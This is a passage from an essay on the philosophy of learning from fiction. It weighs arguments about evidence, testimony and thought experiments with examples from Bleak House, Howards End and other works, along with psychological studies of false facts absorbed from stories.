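His position had not changed much by 2024, when the *Croatian Journal of Philosophy* published an issue marking thirty years since the book appeared. *Introduction* (Vidmar Jovanović, Slugan and Grčki 2024) summarises Lamarque's contribution to the issue as the view that interpretation should be concerned with value rather than meaning. In that contribution, Lamarque says we should ask whether the work supports an interpretation and whether the interpretation enriches our experience of the work. One of his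 examples is the critic Marilyn French's reading of *Othello* as a play about male attitudes to women, in which the villain Iago speaks "the ordinary wisdom of the male world". On Lamarque's test, we can accept this reading without deciding whether men outside the play think like Iago.

Lamarque then considers the objection that French's ideas of masculine and feminine are too stereotyped. He answers that she finds both in characters of each sex, and that her readings of the plays are mostly illuminating. This defends her as a reader of Shakespeare, but people object to stereotypes of men and women largely because real people don't fit them, so someone who makes that objection to French is already comparing her interpretation with the world. Another contributor, Nellie Wieland, rejects Lamarque's separation altogether. According to Vidmar Jovanović and colleagues, she argues that literary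 fiction is meant to compel readers to form beliefs about the world as it is.

This argument leaves room for moral learning. In *Middlemarch*, Dorothea realises that Casaubon has "an equivalent centre of self", from which everything looks different. Suppose that a reader comes to see her own disappointing father in this way and treats him more fairly. Lamarque and Olsen can accept that she has learned something from Eliot. In a passage Della Zazzera quotes, they write that by reflecting on ideas in fiction "we learn to reflect with those conceptions in other contexts". They would deny only that this is what makes *Middlemarch* a great novel, just as visitors can learn about medieval engineering from a cathedral without thinking that this is what makes it beautiful.

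The theory is a greater problem for literary cognitivists, who claim that a work is better as literature because of what it teaches. Its arguments work fairly well against the idea that a novel needs a true theme, but much less well against the idea that *Middlemarch* is better because Eliot understood disappointed people. Many cognitivists would be content with the second idea.

If Lamarque and Olsen are even partly right, however, a novel's greatness is poor evidence that its theme is true, although readers often trust great writers about life because of their greatness. *King Lear* is equally great whether we find despair or redemption in it, and Orwell admired *Gulliver's Travels* while rejecting Swift's view of humanity. A school may choose well when it picks set books for their literary merit, but their merit doesn't show that what they suggest about how to live is right.

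## Bleak House: can an invented story be evidence?

Charles Dickens published *Bleak House* in monthly parts in 1852 and 1853. Much of it concerns Jarndyce and Jarndyce, a lawsuit over a will that has gone on so long that nobody alive understands it. The suit is in the Court of Chancery, the English court that dealt with wills and trusts. Richard Carstone, a young man who may inherit, gives up one career after another because he expects the suit to make him rich. Someone eventually finds a later will in his favour, but by then legal costs have used up the estate, and Richard dies soon afterwards.

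Stolnitz accepts that a reader could take a truth from *Bleak House*, that estate litigation in Chancery "moved very slowly". This is a better candidate than the lesson he took from *Pride and Prejudice*, because it is definite and many people today don't know it, so they can't call it banal. But Stolnitz objects, in passages Vidmar quotes, that this truth "was knowable before the fictions appeared" and that the fiction "does not and cannot provide the evidence" for it.

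The first objection repeats the complaint about familiarity and is weak for the same reason. Parliament was already reforming Chancery while *Bleak House* was coming out in monthly parts, so the facts were public, but a reader in Boston may still have first learned them from Dickens. Stolnitz's point about evidence is more serious because it applies to this reader too. She has come to believe something true about Chancery, but her only grounds are the misfortunes of fictional characters.

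### Suggesting and supporting

The American philosopher Monroe Beardsley distinguished between suggesting a hypothesis and supporting it. The chemist August Kekulé said that he thought of the ring structure of benzene after dreaming of a snake with its tail in its mouth. The dream suggested the hypothesis but gave other chemists no reason to accept it, so they had to look for evidence in the laboratory. On this view, *Bleak House* can suggest an idea about Chancery to a reader, but she has to look elsewhere to find out whether it is true.

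The no-evidence argument can be set out as follows:

1. Anyone who knows that a general claim about the world is true has some warrant for it, such as real cases or a reliable source.
2. The cases in a novel are not real cases, because the author invented them.
3. A novelist, as a novelist, is not a reliable source about the world.
4. Therefore, a reader who has only a novel to go on does not know any general claim about the world that she takes from it.

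The difficulty is greater than Premise 2 suggests, because authors also arrange what they invent to suit their theses. Dickens decided that the new will would turn up just when the money ran out. The Common Reader's *Bleak House, the great English novel* quotes Dickens's contemporary Sir Henry Maine, who remarked that Dickens "hardly ever wrote a novel without attacking an abuse" and gave Chancery as an example. A journalist with the same aim might pick the worst lawsuits he could find, but he would have to choose from real ones.

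When the novel came out as a book, Dickens added a preface insisting that what he had written about Chancery was substantially true. His evidence for this came from outside the story. He cited a real suit that had begun nearly twenty years earlier and had already cost seventy thousand pounds.

In the same preface, Dickens defends the death of Krook, a drunken rag-and-bottle dealer who burns to ashes by spontaneous combustion. The critic George Henry Lewes had protested that this was impossible, and Dickens replied that there were about thirty cases on record. Dickens was right about the court but wrong about spontaneous combustion, and someone who had only the story could not have told which account was true, because he describes both with equal conviction.

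### Two novels about slavery

Stolnitz also objects that contradictions between literary works "are tolerated effortlessly, if they are ever remarked". Vidmar's example is *Uncle Tom's Cabin* and *Gone with the Wind*. In Harriet Beecher Stowe's 1852 novel, a Kentucky farmer sells Tom to pay his debts, and a later owner has him beaten to death. In Margaret Mitchell's 1936 novel, the slaves in Scarlett O'Hara's household are mostly loyal and contented. Bookshops stock both novels despite their conflicting pictures of slavery, and nobody expects the publishers to withdraw one of them.

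But people did remark on the contradiction, and they cared which picture was true. Mitchell's narrator mocks Northern women who treat *Uncle Tom's Cabin* as a revelation second only to the Bible. In the 1850s, defenders of slavery published a series of novels in reply to Stowe, and she answered her critics with *A Key to Uncle Tom's Cabin*, a book of laws, court cases and newspaper advertisements for runaway slaves.

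Stolnitz could point out that the *Key* is not a novel. If Tom's death were evidence that slavery was cruel, the contentment of the O'Haras' slaves would be evidence that it was mild. We know that Stowe was much nearer the truth from the records and from what formerly enslaved people said and wrote. A reader with only the two novels could not have worked this out from the plots, and neither could a machine trained only on them.

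Vidmar replies that philosophers contradict each other too, as when Kant rejects Hume's account of causation, and we don't conclude that philosophy is worthless. The comparison is only partly fair, because Kant gave arguments against Hume that others could examine, while Mitchell answered Stowe with another story.

Vidmar also explains why fiction contains factual mistakes. Dickens sometimes relied on physiognomy, the theory that faces reveal character, because educated people of his time accepted it. Ibsen's play *Ghosts* rests on a mistaken account of syphilis, yet she finds its portrait of a damaged family just as illuminating. Her explanation clears Dickens and Ibsen of carelessness, but it doesn't help a reader in 1853 who came away believing in physiognomy. It also doesn't excuse the way Dickens depicts Krook's death, since Lewes had told him that he was wrong.

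### How far should a story change a reader's mind?

Evidence comes in degrees, although the no-evidence argument makes it sound like something a novel either has or lacks. The numbers that follow are made up for illustration. Suppose a reader who knows little about English courts assigns a probability of 0.3 to the claim that Chancery suits often last for decades, and then reads *Bleak House*. How far she should change her mind depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that Dickens would have written such a story if the claim were true, divided by the probability that he would have written it if the claim were false.

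If he was equally likely to write it in either case, the ratio is 1, and she should still give the claim a probability of 0.3. But suppose she learns that he had researched the court and, if it had been quick and cheap, would probably have chosen another target. She might then put the ratio at 3. Her odds were 3 to 7, and multiplying them by 3 gives 9 to 7, which is a probability of 9/16, or about 0.56.

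So an invented story can be evidence, because the ratio can differ from 1 even though Richard Carstone never lived. But the extra support comes from what the reader knows about Dickens, not from anything that happens to Richard. Dickens had worked as a court reporter, and in 1844 he sued in Chancery to stop publishers who had pirated *A Christmas Carol*. He won but still had to pay heavy costs. An angry essay by Dickens would have been at least as good evidence as the novel.

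A probability of 0.56 is also far too low to count as knowledge. A second novelist who had done separate research might raise it to about 0.79, but one who had only read Dickens would add nothing. The ratio can also fall below 1, because novelists like unusual events. If a certain kind of story is half as likely to be written when such events are common as when they are not, a reader who started at 0.3 should drop to about 0.18.

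Mrs Jellyby in *Bleak House* is a good test case for what could justify a ratio above 1 for a moral claim. She spends her days writing letters about a settlement in Africa while her children go dirty and fall down the stairs. Dickens plainly thinks she is wrong, and many readers have concluded that people owe more to their own children than to distant strangers, however great the strangers' need. Some moral philosophers deny this. Dickens also arranged these events to fit his thesis, since the African settlement fails when the local king tries to sell the settlers for rum.

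Dickens could ask a solicitor how long lawsuits took, but he had nobody to ask about this. He wrote the chapters because he was convinced, and he would have written the same chapters if his conviction had been mistaken. The ratio is above 1 only if his moral convictions tended to be right. A reader who tried to judge that from his record would have to rely on her own moral beliefs, and the record is mixed. While *Bleak House* was still being serialised, he published an essay in which he said that "savages" should be "civilised off the face of the earth", so he was probably not a reliable judge of what English people owed to Africans.

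Some moral conclusions are easier to support because they depend partly on facts. A reader may already think it wrong for a court to ruin innocent people. If the novel gives her some reason to believe that Chancery ruins them, it also gives her some reason to conclude that Parliament should reform Chancery. Many of the moral lessons people have taken from Dickens are probably of this kind. Mrs Jellyby's case is different, because two people could agree about every fact of her household and still disagree about whether her work justified neglecting it.

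### The novelist as a witness

Vidmar rejects premise 3 of the no-evidence argument, the claim that a novelist is not a reliable source. She thinks we should regard a literary work as a special kind of testimony, with the author as informant and the reader as listener. She argues in her doctoral thesis, *The nature of fictional testimony* (2013), that authors can meet the two conditions we set for ordinary witnesses, sincerity and reliability. Realist novelists in particular observe and do research. Dostoevsky said that his years in a Siberian prison had made him sensitive to the finer points of human psychology.

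An obvious difficulty is that a novelist, unlike a witness, asks readers to imagine what they are told rather than believe it. Vidmar borrows an answer from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, who holds that we learn from what people say, not from what they believe. One of Lackey's examples is a schoolteacher who privately rejects the theory of evolution but teaches it accurately because it is on the syllabus. Her pupils come to know something that she doesn't believe. But the teacher is reliable because she follows a textbook that experts have checked, and Dickens had no such check when he wrote about Krook.

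Genre can give readers some reason to believe what a novel says. *Learning from Fiction* (Currie, Ferguson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a reader who learns from Hilary Mantel's *Bring Up the Bodies* that Anne Boleyn was tried for treason and executed. The reader can reasonably believe this because historical novels normally keep to the major known events of their period. The reader has much less reason to believe that Boleyn was as malign as Mantel makes her, because the records are unclear about her character and historical novelists freely speculate about motives. Moral lessons tend to depend on character and motive, where the genre's conventions are least reliable.

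Vidmar thinks readers don't have to trust authors blindly, because their experience of life and of literature gives them a safety net. Even a glimpse of a novel by Theodore Dreiser or Henry James, she thinks, is enough to distinguish it from one by the romance writer Danielle Steel. It surely is, but a glimpse shows only that Dreiser is serious, and serious writers can be wrong. To judge whether he is also accurate, a reader needs to know something about his subject already.

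Moral claims face a further problem. Currie and colleagues note that many philosophers who readily accept someone's word about facts think it too passive to accept it about right and wrong. Vidmar partly answers this by having readers weigh what an author tells them against their own beliefs. She writes that confirmation of the truths in literature "comes from life and experience". But Stolnitz said much the same when he denied that the novel itself confirms anything. He and Vidmar still disagree about whether a reader who gets an idea from Dickens and confirms it from life has learned it from Dickens.

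### Jones's two routes

Jones (2019), in *The Paradox of Fact from Fiction*, describes two ways a belief picked up from fiction could become justified. He calls the first "fiction suggests – real world attests". After reading *Caleb's Crossing*, Geraldine Brooks's novel about the first Native American graduate of Harvard, Jones believed that the Puritans often drank weak beer for breakfast. He says he came to know this only later, when he looked it up.

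A reader may also find evidence by chance, or may have had it all along. A story by Oscar Wilde mentions Tartars who drink mare's milk. Jones imagines a reader who then remembers a farming family she used to know. They did some milking in the mornings but kept no cows or goats, which suggests that they milked mares.

Jones doubts that people learn much this way. Few readers look things up, and those who come across the evidence by chance would have done so without the novel. He also thinks they would learn more, and with less risk of error, by spending the time on experts or even talking to friends. The point about chance seems too harsh, since a novel can make a reader notice evidence she would otherwise have overlooked.

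Readers can take this route with moral claims too. Jones suggests that someone who has picked up a view about the importance of romantic love could read philosophers' arguments for and against it, or construct her own. A reader who is uneasy about Mrs Jellyby could do the same for duties to strangers. She might conclude that Mrs Jellyby was right about her duties to people in Africa and only needed someone to look after her children.

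The second route is the "resemblance shortcut". If a reader has good reason to think the fictional world is like the real one in the relevant respects, she can draw conclusions about the real world from the fictional one. Jones's example is Jhumpa Lahiri's novel about Indian radicals around 1970, which matches the historical record in many details. The novel implies that the police often executed dissidents without trial, so a reader can reasonably think the real police sometimes did. The novel itself supplies part of the justification, because each accurate detail makes the next one more credible.

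A reader of *Bleak House* could reason in the same way. Lincoln's Inn is where Dickens puts it, and his lawyers, clerks and law stationers do what such people really did, so perhaps the costs are accurate too. But Krook's shop is also next to Lincoln's Inn, and the same reasoning would lead to a false conclusion about his death. Jones points out that to know how closely a novel matches the world, a reader has to know the relevant part of the world, and the more she knows about it, the less she can learn from the novel.

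Trust in the author could fill the gap, but it is hard to establish. Jones used to carry William Kennedy's novels around Albany, New York, as a guide to what had stood there before the strip malls, and he worked hard to check them against historical sources. When he asked Kennedy at a book signing what a novelist may alter, Kennedy told him, "In fiction, you can change anything."

Jones's most useful example for moral learning is *Black Beauty*, Anna Sewell's novel about a horse. A reader may easily finish it thinking that it is wrong to own horses. This may well be true in the novel, because Sewell's horses reason like people. Real horses don't, so to apply the lesson to them, the reader must first decide whether owning an animal is wrong only if it can reason. She can't settle that from the novel, and if she can settle it herself, she hardly needs the novel to teach her the lesson. Jones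 also discusses truths that hold in every possible world, which would need no evidence from events. A defence of moral learning from contrasting characters relies on a similar idea.

### Exams for readers

Gregory Currie's book *Imagining and Knowing* (2020) argues for a largely sceptical view of what fiction teaches. Currie doubts, among other things, whether fiction has the checks that learning needs. Currie and colleagues compare learning from novels with learning French or plumbing. Many people readily say that novels have taught them a lot, but a school would give its pupils a French exam rather than accept their assurances that they had learned the language very well. We can also find out fairly easily whether an apprentice plumber can mend a pipe.

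In *The Golden Bowl*, Henry James traces the small steps by which a father and daughter reach an understanding, and critics admire his psychological insight. But we have no established way to check whether real people would behave like that. A reader with a mistaken idea of fathers and daughters may never find out, unlike a plumber whose botched pipe leaks.

Currie and colleagues also worry that readers can't easily separate what matters to a moral question from what merely moves them. Authors can make an outlook attractive by giving it to attractive characters. In *Bleak House*, the kind and modest Esther Summerson, who narrates half the novel, notices the Jellyby children and looks after them. It takes some effort to remember that her kindness is no argument against Mrs Jellyby's opinions. But people also use plenty of rhetoric when they try to change each other's moral views in real life.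 Currie and colleagues point out that a novel at least lets readers stop and think, which is harder when listening to someone with an authoritative voice.

They accept that imagined events can tell us something too. Someone who wants to know how a plan might go wrong would be foolish to wait until it did. The film *Fail Safe* (1964) purports to show how an accidental American nuclear attack on the Soviet Union could happen despite the controls then in place. If the film had represented those controls accurately, viewers would have had some reason to think nuclear war more likely than they had thought. But it is widely accepted that the film got the controls wrong.

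This is a better reply to premise 2 than either of Jones's shortcuts, and it works for *Bleak House*. In the novel the lawyers' costs come out of the disputed estate, so they lose nothing by delay and the estate shrinks every year. Anyone who knows that real costs were paid this way can follow Dickens's story as a piece of reasoning and see that a suit could consume everything the parties were fighting over. It doesn't matter that the Jarndyces are imaginary, just as it doesn't matter that an engineer's imagined flood hasn't happened. The reasoning needs a true premise about costs, which the reader has to get from somewhere else. It also shows only that estates could disappear this way, not how many did.

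### False facts from stories

Psychologists have studied what readers actually come to believe from fiction, rather than what they would be justified in believing, mostly by putting factual claims in short stories. In *Learning Facts From Fiction*, Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003) gave people stories containing claims about the real world and later tested their general knowledge. In a typical story, a character says he wants to cross the Pacific, the world's largest ocean. Other readers got a version in which he calls the Atlantic the largest, or one in which he doesn't name the ocean. Those who read that the Atlantic was the largest were more likely to give that answer on the test.

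Marsh and Fazio (2006), in *Learning errors from fiction*, tried to prevent this in three experiments. In the first they warned students that the stories contained errors, but the students relied on the stories as much as ever. In the second they warned everybody and simplified some of the stories to a twelve-year-old's reading level, to leave readers more attention for spotting mistakes. That didn't help either, which counts against a suggestion that James's difficult prose makes readers less critical. In the third they asked readers to look for an error after every sentence, which reduced the effect but did not remove it. According to Dreyer (2013), readers still repeated 5 per cent of the errors they had noticed while reading.

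Later experiments have repeatedly found the basic effect. One, Houghton, Poirier and Klin's *Credible narrators and misinformed readers* (2023), gave 72 students two stories containing twenty-four facts. After each story, the students spent five minutes on a puzzle and then took a test, with instructions to leave a question blank if they didn't know the answer.

| What the story contained | Correct answers | The planted wrong answer |
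|---|---|---|
| The correct fact | 51% | 4% |
| No answer | 31% | 5% |
| The wrong fact | 21% | 37% |

The students who had read the correct fact in a story did much better than those who had read no answer, so in one sense they learned from the stories. But students absorbed the false facts at least as readily. In terms of the likelihood ratio, they behaved as if a sentence in a story were decent evidence whether or not it was true, although a test answer is only a rough guide to what someone believes.

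*More than true or false* describes an experiment in which Lisa Fazio and colleagues asked participants simple questions two weeks before giving them the stories to read. After reading, some participants gave the story's wrong answer to questions they had originally got right. This is a problem for Vidmar, who relies on what readers already know to protect them from a story's errors.

In a second experiment, Houghton and colleagues also varied the narrator. Fifty-two students read a story told by a woman called Wanda. Those who read that she has an excellent memory and studies hard repeated 53 per cent of the false facts, while those who read that she is forgetful and careless repeated 39 per cent. Readers do seem to judge their informants, as Vidmar says. But Wanda is fictional, and whoever wrote the story made up her memory along with everything else. Her memory is therefore no reason to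 believe what she says about oceans, and the students should have judged the author instead.

This result is less secure than the basic one. In a study that began as Houts's thesis *Facts from Fiction* (2021), some narrators discredited themselves with blunders, such as saying that the pilgrims sailed on the *Titanic*. Readers still picked up plausible errors from these narrators. The blunders only made readers less likely to correctly answer test questions about true things the narrator said afterward.

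It is also unclear how much of this is due to fiction. Fazio, Dolan and Marsh, in *Learning misinformation from fictional sources*, point out that a reader absorbed in a story may be slow to notice errors, but may also be following the plot too closely to remember a stray fact. Currie and colleagues report one well-known experiment in which it made very little difference whether readers thought a story was true. In another, people who thought they were reading fiction were more likely to accept false claims, including that mental illness is contagious.

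These are mostly small facts with known answers, and people don't usually read *Bleak House* to learn facts of this kind. There is some evidence that stories can also change people's attitudes, for example by making them less prejudiced against other groups, though two researchers who study this give reasons why fiction may also increase bias. Experimenters usually test readers immediately after a short passage, so we know much less about the effects of reading novels for years. Moral claims raise another difficulty. The experimenters could mark "the Atlantic" wrong because they knew the right answer. They could use the same method to find out whether readers of *Bleak House* had come to disapprove of Mrs Jellyby, but to decide whether those readers had learned anything, they would first have to settle what she owed to her children and to Africa.

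## Contrasting characters in a novel: Carroll's reply from thought experiments

More facts about households like the Jellybys' would not tell us what Mrs Jellyby owed her children. Philosophers often approach such questions by inventing stories of their own. Noël Carroll pointed out that this makes it hard for them to object that nobody can learn from a novel because its author invented it. His article "The Wheel of Virtue" sets out the banality, no-evidence and no-argument arguments, and answers all three by comparing novels with philosophers' thought experiments.

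In a famous example from Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon tells Socrates about a shepherd who finds a ring that makes him invisible and uses it to seduce the queen, kill the king and take the throne. Just people usually avoid punishment and enjoy a good name, so it is hard to tell whether they value justice or only these rewards. Someone with the ring could act unjustly and keep the rewards, so Glaucon can ask whether anyone has a reason to be just when nobody will find out. Three centuries later, Cicero complained that philosophers who dismissed the story because it never happened had missed the point.

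### What a stopped clock can teach

A thought experiment tests a general claim against people's judgement of a particular situation, usually an invented one. In a short example from Bertrand Russell, a man looks at a stopped clock at a moment when it happens to show the right time. He has a true belief about the time and a good reason for it, since clocks are usually reliable, but most people say that he doesn't know what time it is. If they are right, knowledge takes more than a true belief and a good reason.

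According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments*, the central question about thought experiments is how people can learn about reality just by thinking. Carroll, quoted in Vidmar's *Thought Experiments, Hypotheses, and Cognitive Dimension of Literary Fiction*, answers that thought experiments draw on "the knowledge that underwrites our ability to apply concepts competently". English speakers can hear that "the red big bus" is wrong, though few could state the rule for adjective order. Similarly, people can tell that the man with the clock doesn't know the time before they can say what he lacks.

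Carroll's reply to the sceptics then runs roughly as follows:

1. Philosophers gain knowledge from thought experiments, although the events in them never happened.
2. They can do this because a thought experiment makes them apply concepts they already have, which takes no new observations.
3. Some novels also make readers apply their concepts to invented cases.
4. Therefore, readers can gain knowledge from those novels in the same way.

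If this is right, the no-evidence argument is wrong about the kind of evidence needed. Russell's clock doesn't have to exist, because his conclusion is about what counts as knowing, and the evidence for it is our judgement of the case. The banality argument is also wrong, because people can have a concept without having noticed what follows from it. Everyone who hears about the clock can already use the word "know", but many have never noticed that a person with a true belief and a good reason for it might still not know. Carroll says that thought experiments bring out connections between things we already know that were "hitherto recessive or obscure". Baccarini's meat-eater made a connection like this between her beliefs about animals and butchers, which she had never put together before.

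Carroll thinks the supposedly missing argument takes place in the reader's mind. A novelist doesn't need to add a proof, just as Russell didn't need to add one to his stopped-clock example. Gibson would object that a novel deserves no credit for an insight that exists only in the reader. But people who think about Russell's clock also draw the conclusion themselves, and we still credit him with the example because he chose the details that make the conclusion easy to draw.

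Some philosophers doubt premise 1, or at least that the story contributes much. John Norton calls thought experiments "merely picturesque arguments". If he is right, a plain statement of the argument would teach us just as much, and a novel that worked like a thought experiment would make the same argument at much greater length. Nenad Miščević held instead that people build a mental model of the situation and find things out by manipulating it. For example, someone asked how many windows her flat has will probably imagine walking through the rooms and count them. She knew the answer in a sense but had never put it into words.

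David Davies thinks Miščević's theory is what a literary cognitivist needs. On this theory, a reader tests a novel as she follows it, because she builds her model of the characters from what she has absorbed about people. According to Vidmar, Davies says that this kind of learning requires "reliability in the reader" rather than in the author. So Dickens's error about spontaneous combustion wouldn't matter, but it would matter a great deal if the reader had absorbed something false.

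### The wheel of virtue in *Howards End*

Carroll thinks that many novels suit this kind of work because their authors arrange characters in a "wheel of virtue". These characters have the same virtue or vice to different degrees or in different forms, so that readers compare them. His main example is E. M. Forster's *Howards End* (1910), where the virtue is imagination.

Margaret and Helen Schlegel are cultivated sisters with a private income. Henry Wilcox, a rich businessman whom Margaret later marries, tells them that a certain insurance company is about to fail and that a poor clerk they know there, Leonard Bast, should leave at once. They pass on the advice. Leonard moves to a worse job and soon loses it, while the insurance company survives. Helen blames Henry for this. She sleeps with Leonard and becomes pregnant, and Henry's son Charles later attacks Leonard, who has a weak heart and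 dies. The main characters compare roughly like this:

| Character | Imagines well | Fails to imagine |
|---|---|---|
| Henry | How a business might do | What his careless advice has done to Leonard |
| Charles | Threats to the family's property | Almost anything about people outside the family |
| Tibby, the sisters' brother | Music and ideas | Other people, who have never much interested him |
| Helen | What Leonard has suffered | What will happen when she brings him and his wife, uninvited, to a Wilcox wedding |
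| Leonard | A life of books and adventure | That the sisters prefer his all-night walk in the woods to the authors he keeps naming |
| Margaret | How things look to Henry and to Helen | At first, how little Henry will change |

A reader may start the novel thinking that imagination is a gift for art and ideas. Tibby has plenty of imagination in this sense, but it does nothing for anybody he meets. Comparing him with Margaret may persuade the reader that imagination as a moral virtue is instead a readiness to see how life looks to someone else. Helen complicates this idea, because she feels Leonard's misfortune more keenly than anyone, yet her help leaves him worse off. She never pictures what it will be like for him to receive it.

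Years earlier, Henry had an affair with the woman who is now Leonard's wife, and Margaret has forgiven him for it. When the pregnant Helen asks to spend one night in his empty house, he refuses. Margaret asks him, "Do you see the connection?" He doesn't. Henry has some imagination, since he can work out what a rival will do next, but he can't see his own conduct as he sees other people's. By judging one character against another, the reader has reached a more exact idea of the virtue.

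Carroll's account helps with a difficulty in Goldman's reading of *Pride and Prejudice*. Goldman said that moral maturity requires empathy, sound judgement and the will to act, but it was hard to see how Austen had defended the claim. For Carroll, the defence lies in how readers judge her characters. They may find that Jane is kind but easily fooled, and that Mr Bennet sees through everyone but does nothing. If they wouldn't call either morally mature, they have some reason to think that maturity takes more than kindness or perceptiveness alone.

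The comparisons are less controlled than this makes them sound. Leonard and Margaret differ in imagination, but also in sex, schooling and above all income. Leonard might have had Margaret's kind of imagination if he had grown up with her money. A scientist who compared two patients this different could not tell which difference mattered.

### Is a novel an experiment?

The philosopher Catherine Elgin thinks that authors can make one feature stand out from the rest. She says that an item exemplifies a feature if it both has the feature and refers to it. A tailor's swatch, for example, is blue and also stands for the blue cloth in the shop. Similarly, all paint is viscous, and most painters just use its viscosity, but Jackson Pollock draws attention to it in *Number One* with clots, dribbles and spatters. Elgin later applied the idea to literature, and argued that a work of fiction is an elaborate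 thought experiment whose author contrives situations "so that patterns and properties stand out".

Elgin's definition fits the swatch better than it fits Henry, because the swatch really is blue, whereas Henry lacks imagination only in the story. An invented example can still show readers what a lack of imagination would be like. But unlike a real swatch, which proves that someone has made cloth of that colour, Henry doesn't prove that people like him exist.

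Miščević himself did not count novels as strict thought experiments. He said that a strict thought experiment has knowledge as its main purpose and must give a clear result, while readers often admire ambiguity in a novel. Davies (2024), in *Miščević On Thought Experiments*, replies that some novels meet both conditions. His best example also involves Forster, who wrote in a 1938 essay that he would put his friends before his country. On some accounts, Graham Greene wrote *The Third Man* to show that this choice could be wrong. Harry Lime sells diluted penicillin in Vienna after the war, with terrible results for the children who receive it. When his old friend Martins learns of this, he helps the police trap him.

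Greene's story shows a strength of Carroll's reply. Stowe and Mitchell could not settle what slavery was like by inventing slaves, but a single invented case can refute a principle that is supposed to hold in every possible case. A reader who thinks Martins was right to betray Lime has found an exception to the rule that friends always come first, though this exception doesn't support the opposite rule that they never do.

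The exception may not be the one Greene wanted. Martins turns against Lime because of the children, who have nothing to do with his country. A reader could think Martins did the right thing and still agree with Forster that friends matter more than countries. Even a story with a clear purpose may test a different principle from the one its author intended.

Vidmar would restrict the comparison differently. She argues that it suits science fiction and dystopias, such as *Brave New World*, because readers know that the situations in them have never occurred. Realist novelists try to describe life as it is, so she thinks it inappropriate to read their novels, which would include *Howards End*, as thought experiments. But thought experiments can also describe ordinary events. Real people have surely trusted a stopped clock that happened to show the right time, and Miščević even allowed that some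 cases in thought experiments could be real. Carroll's reply depends on whether readers use the case to test how a concept applies, which they can do with a likely case as well as an unlikely one.

### Irrelevant details

Borstner and Todorović (2025) give the most thorough recent criticism of the comparison in *Thought Experiments, Fictions, and Irrelevant Details*. They point out that scientists learn from experiments by removing whatever might disturb the result. Philosophers do something similar when they describe a runaway trolley and leave out the weather. Novelists include such details, along with subplots, symbols and appeals to the reader's feelings. Borstner and Todorović conclude that a novel is much more like the untidy natural world than like an experiment.

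Borstner and Todorović also cite psychological evidence that people judge even very short cases badly. Whether people approve of sacrificing someone to save others depends partly on the victim's ethnicity and nationality. People judge a wrong more harshly if they can identify the victim, and they react differently to pushing a man off a bridge than to pulling a lever that kills him. The order in which they read the cases also affects their answers, even among professional philosophers who know the cases well. A novel has far more of these influences than a paragraph about a trolley, so Borstner and Todorović expect it to bias readers more. They admit that few studies have tested this directly. Most of their evidence about novels comes from the experiments on false facts in stories, which did not ask readers for moral judgements.

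Borstner and Todorović's own example is Ursula Le Guin's story "The Matter of Seggri", about a planet with sixteen women for every man. The women run everything and keep the men out of the colleges for their own good, because "what goes to the brain takes from the testicles". Later, when the law changes, the managers of a pottery refuse to employ men because they believe men's hormones would make them unreliable. Men on Earth have said much the same about women. Borstner and Todorović retell the story in one paragraph, without the hero who is raped and betrayed, and find that it still makes the same argument. In their view, the parts they left out made the story more persuasive but gave readers no better reason to accept its conclusion.

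They seem to be right about this story, which depends on a principle that one can state without naming anybody. The same treatment doesn't work on *Howards End*. Suppose a businessman gives some mistaken advice about a company, and a clerk loses his job as a result. Nobody could say whether the businessman lacks imagination without knowing how he gave the advice, whether he gave the clerk another thought, and what he said when he heard the news. In the novel, Henry says that it is all in the day's work and that nobody is to blame. A detail that would be a distraction in a case about killing one to save five may be just what a reader needs to judge someone's character.

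A shorter version therefore isn't always fairer. Borstner and Todorović quote a dilemma from the philosopher Smiljana Gartner that applies to any moral thought experiment. If the case has few details, adding one more might reverse our judgement of it. If it has all the details its inventor could think of, readers will probably just confirm what the inventor already believed. As an alternative, Borstner and Todorović suggest extracting a short thought experiment from the novel and testing that. But an anonymous reviewer pointed out to them that a reader has to decide which details matter morally, and if she can do that, she already seems to have the knowledge that the thought experiment should give her.

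The reviewer's point is too strong. Readers can often find out which details matter by imagining them changed. They can ask whether Henry would have owed Leonard anything if Leonard had kept his job, or whether Helen's generosity would look better if she had sent money quietly instead of making a scene at a wedding. They may not know the answers when they start.

Philosophers routinely do this to each other's cases. Miščević thought that judging the original story was only an early stage, after which people should vary it, compare it with other cases and see how the result fits with their other beliefs. Davies sees this as a further reason to doubt the literary cognitivist's case. Thought experiments owe much of their credibility to this later testing, and people who read novels don't usually do any. A class that tried altering the plot of *Howards End* would be an exception, and so would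 a philosopher who used Henry in an argument about responsibility. Fisher, in *In defence of fictional examples*, thinks that borrowing from fiction in this way can sometimes benefit philosophy. In both cases, though, much of the credit goes to what people do with the novel after reading it.

### Steering the verdict

Forster decides that the insurance company survives, that Leonard's wife was once Henry's mistress, and that Leonard dies under a falling bookcase. He also tells us what Margaret is thinking for most of the book. Given these choices, it is not surprising that readers think Margaret has more imagination than her husband, Henry.

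Philosophers steer their readers too. In the trolley case, for example, they stipulate that nobody can shout a warning. But a philosopher usually says what the case is supposed to prove, and an opponent can reply with a slightly different version. A novelist can hide a bad argument more easily. Borstner and Todorović cite a short satire in which Le Guin mocks vegans by proposing that people live on oxygen, since plants may suffer too. She describes vegetables being "slashed, chopped, mown, ripped to pieces". A reader who is laughing or wincing may not notice that farm animals eat plants, so someone who cared about the suffering of plants would have even more reason to give up meat.

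The reader of *Howards End* has some protection because Forster gives her several characters to compare and doesn't make any of them right about everything. Henry complains that the sisters are sentimental about the poor, and Helen's treatment of Leonard partly supports his complaint. A wheel with one wholly good character and five bad ones would protect the reader much less.

The greater danger may come from the reader, because Carroll's method can only clarify the concepts readers bring to the novel, and some concepts contain prejudices. Baccarini, who defends a version of Carroll's view, discusses a doctor who goes to work among ethnic minorities out of solidarity. The doctor is disappointed with his patients and eventually starts to see laziness and resentment everywhere. He would say that he had learned to see these people more clearly. Baccarini answers that the doctor can still check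 his new impression. He could look up how the patients' behaviour compares with other people's, or ask himself whether he is only hurt that nobody thanked him.

The philosopher Michael DePaul compared training moral perception to the way a horse trainer learns, over many years, to see things in a horse's movement that other people miss. But the trainer finds out that she was wrong when the horse goes lame, whereas a reader who misjudges Margaret Schlegel won't find out unless, like Baccarini's doctor, she goes and checks. A child who has hardly begun to use a word like "considerate" has even less to check a novel against. Carroll's account works best for experienced readers, who already have most of the concepts they need, and this is a problem for anyone who wants to use novels for moral education.

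### Do real people fit the wheel?

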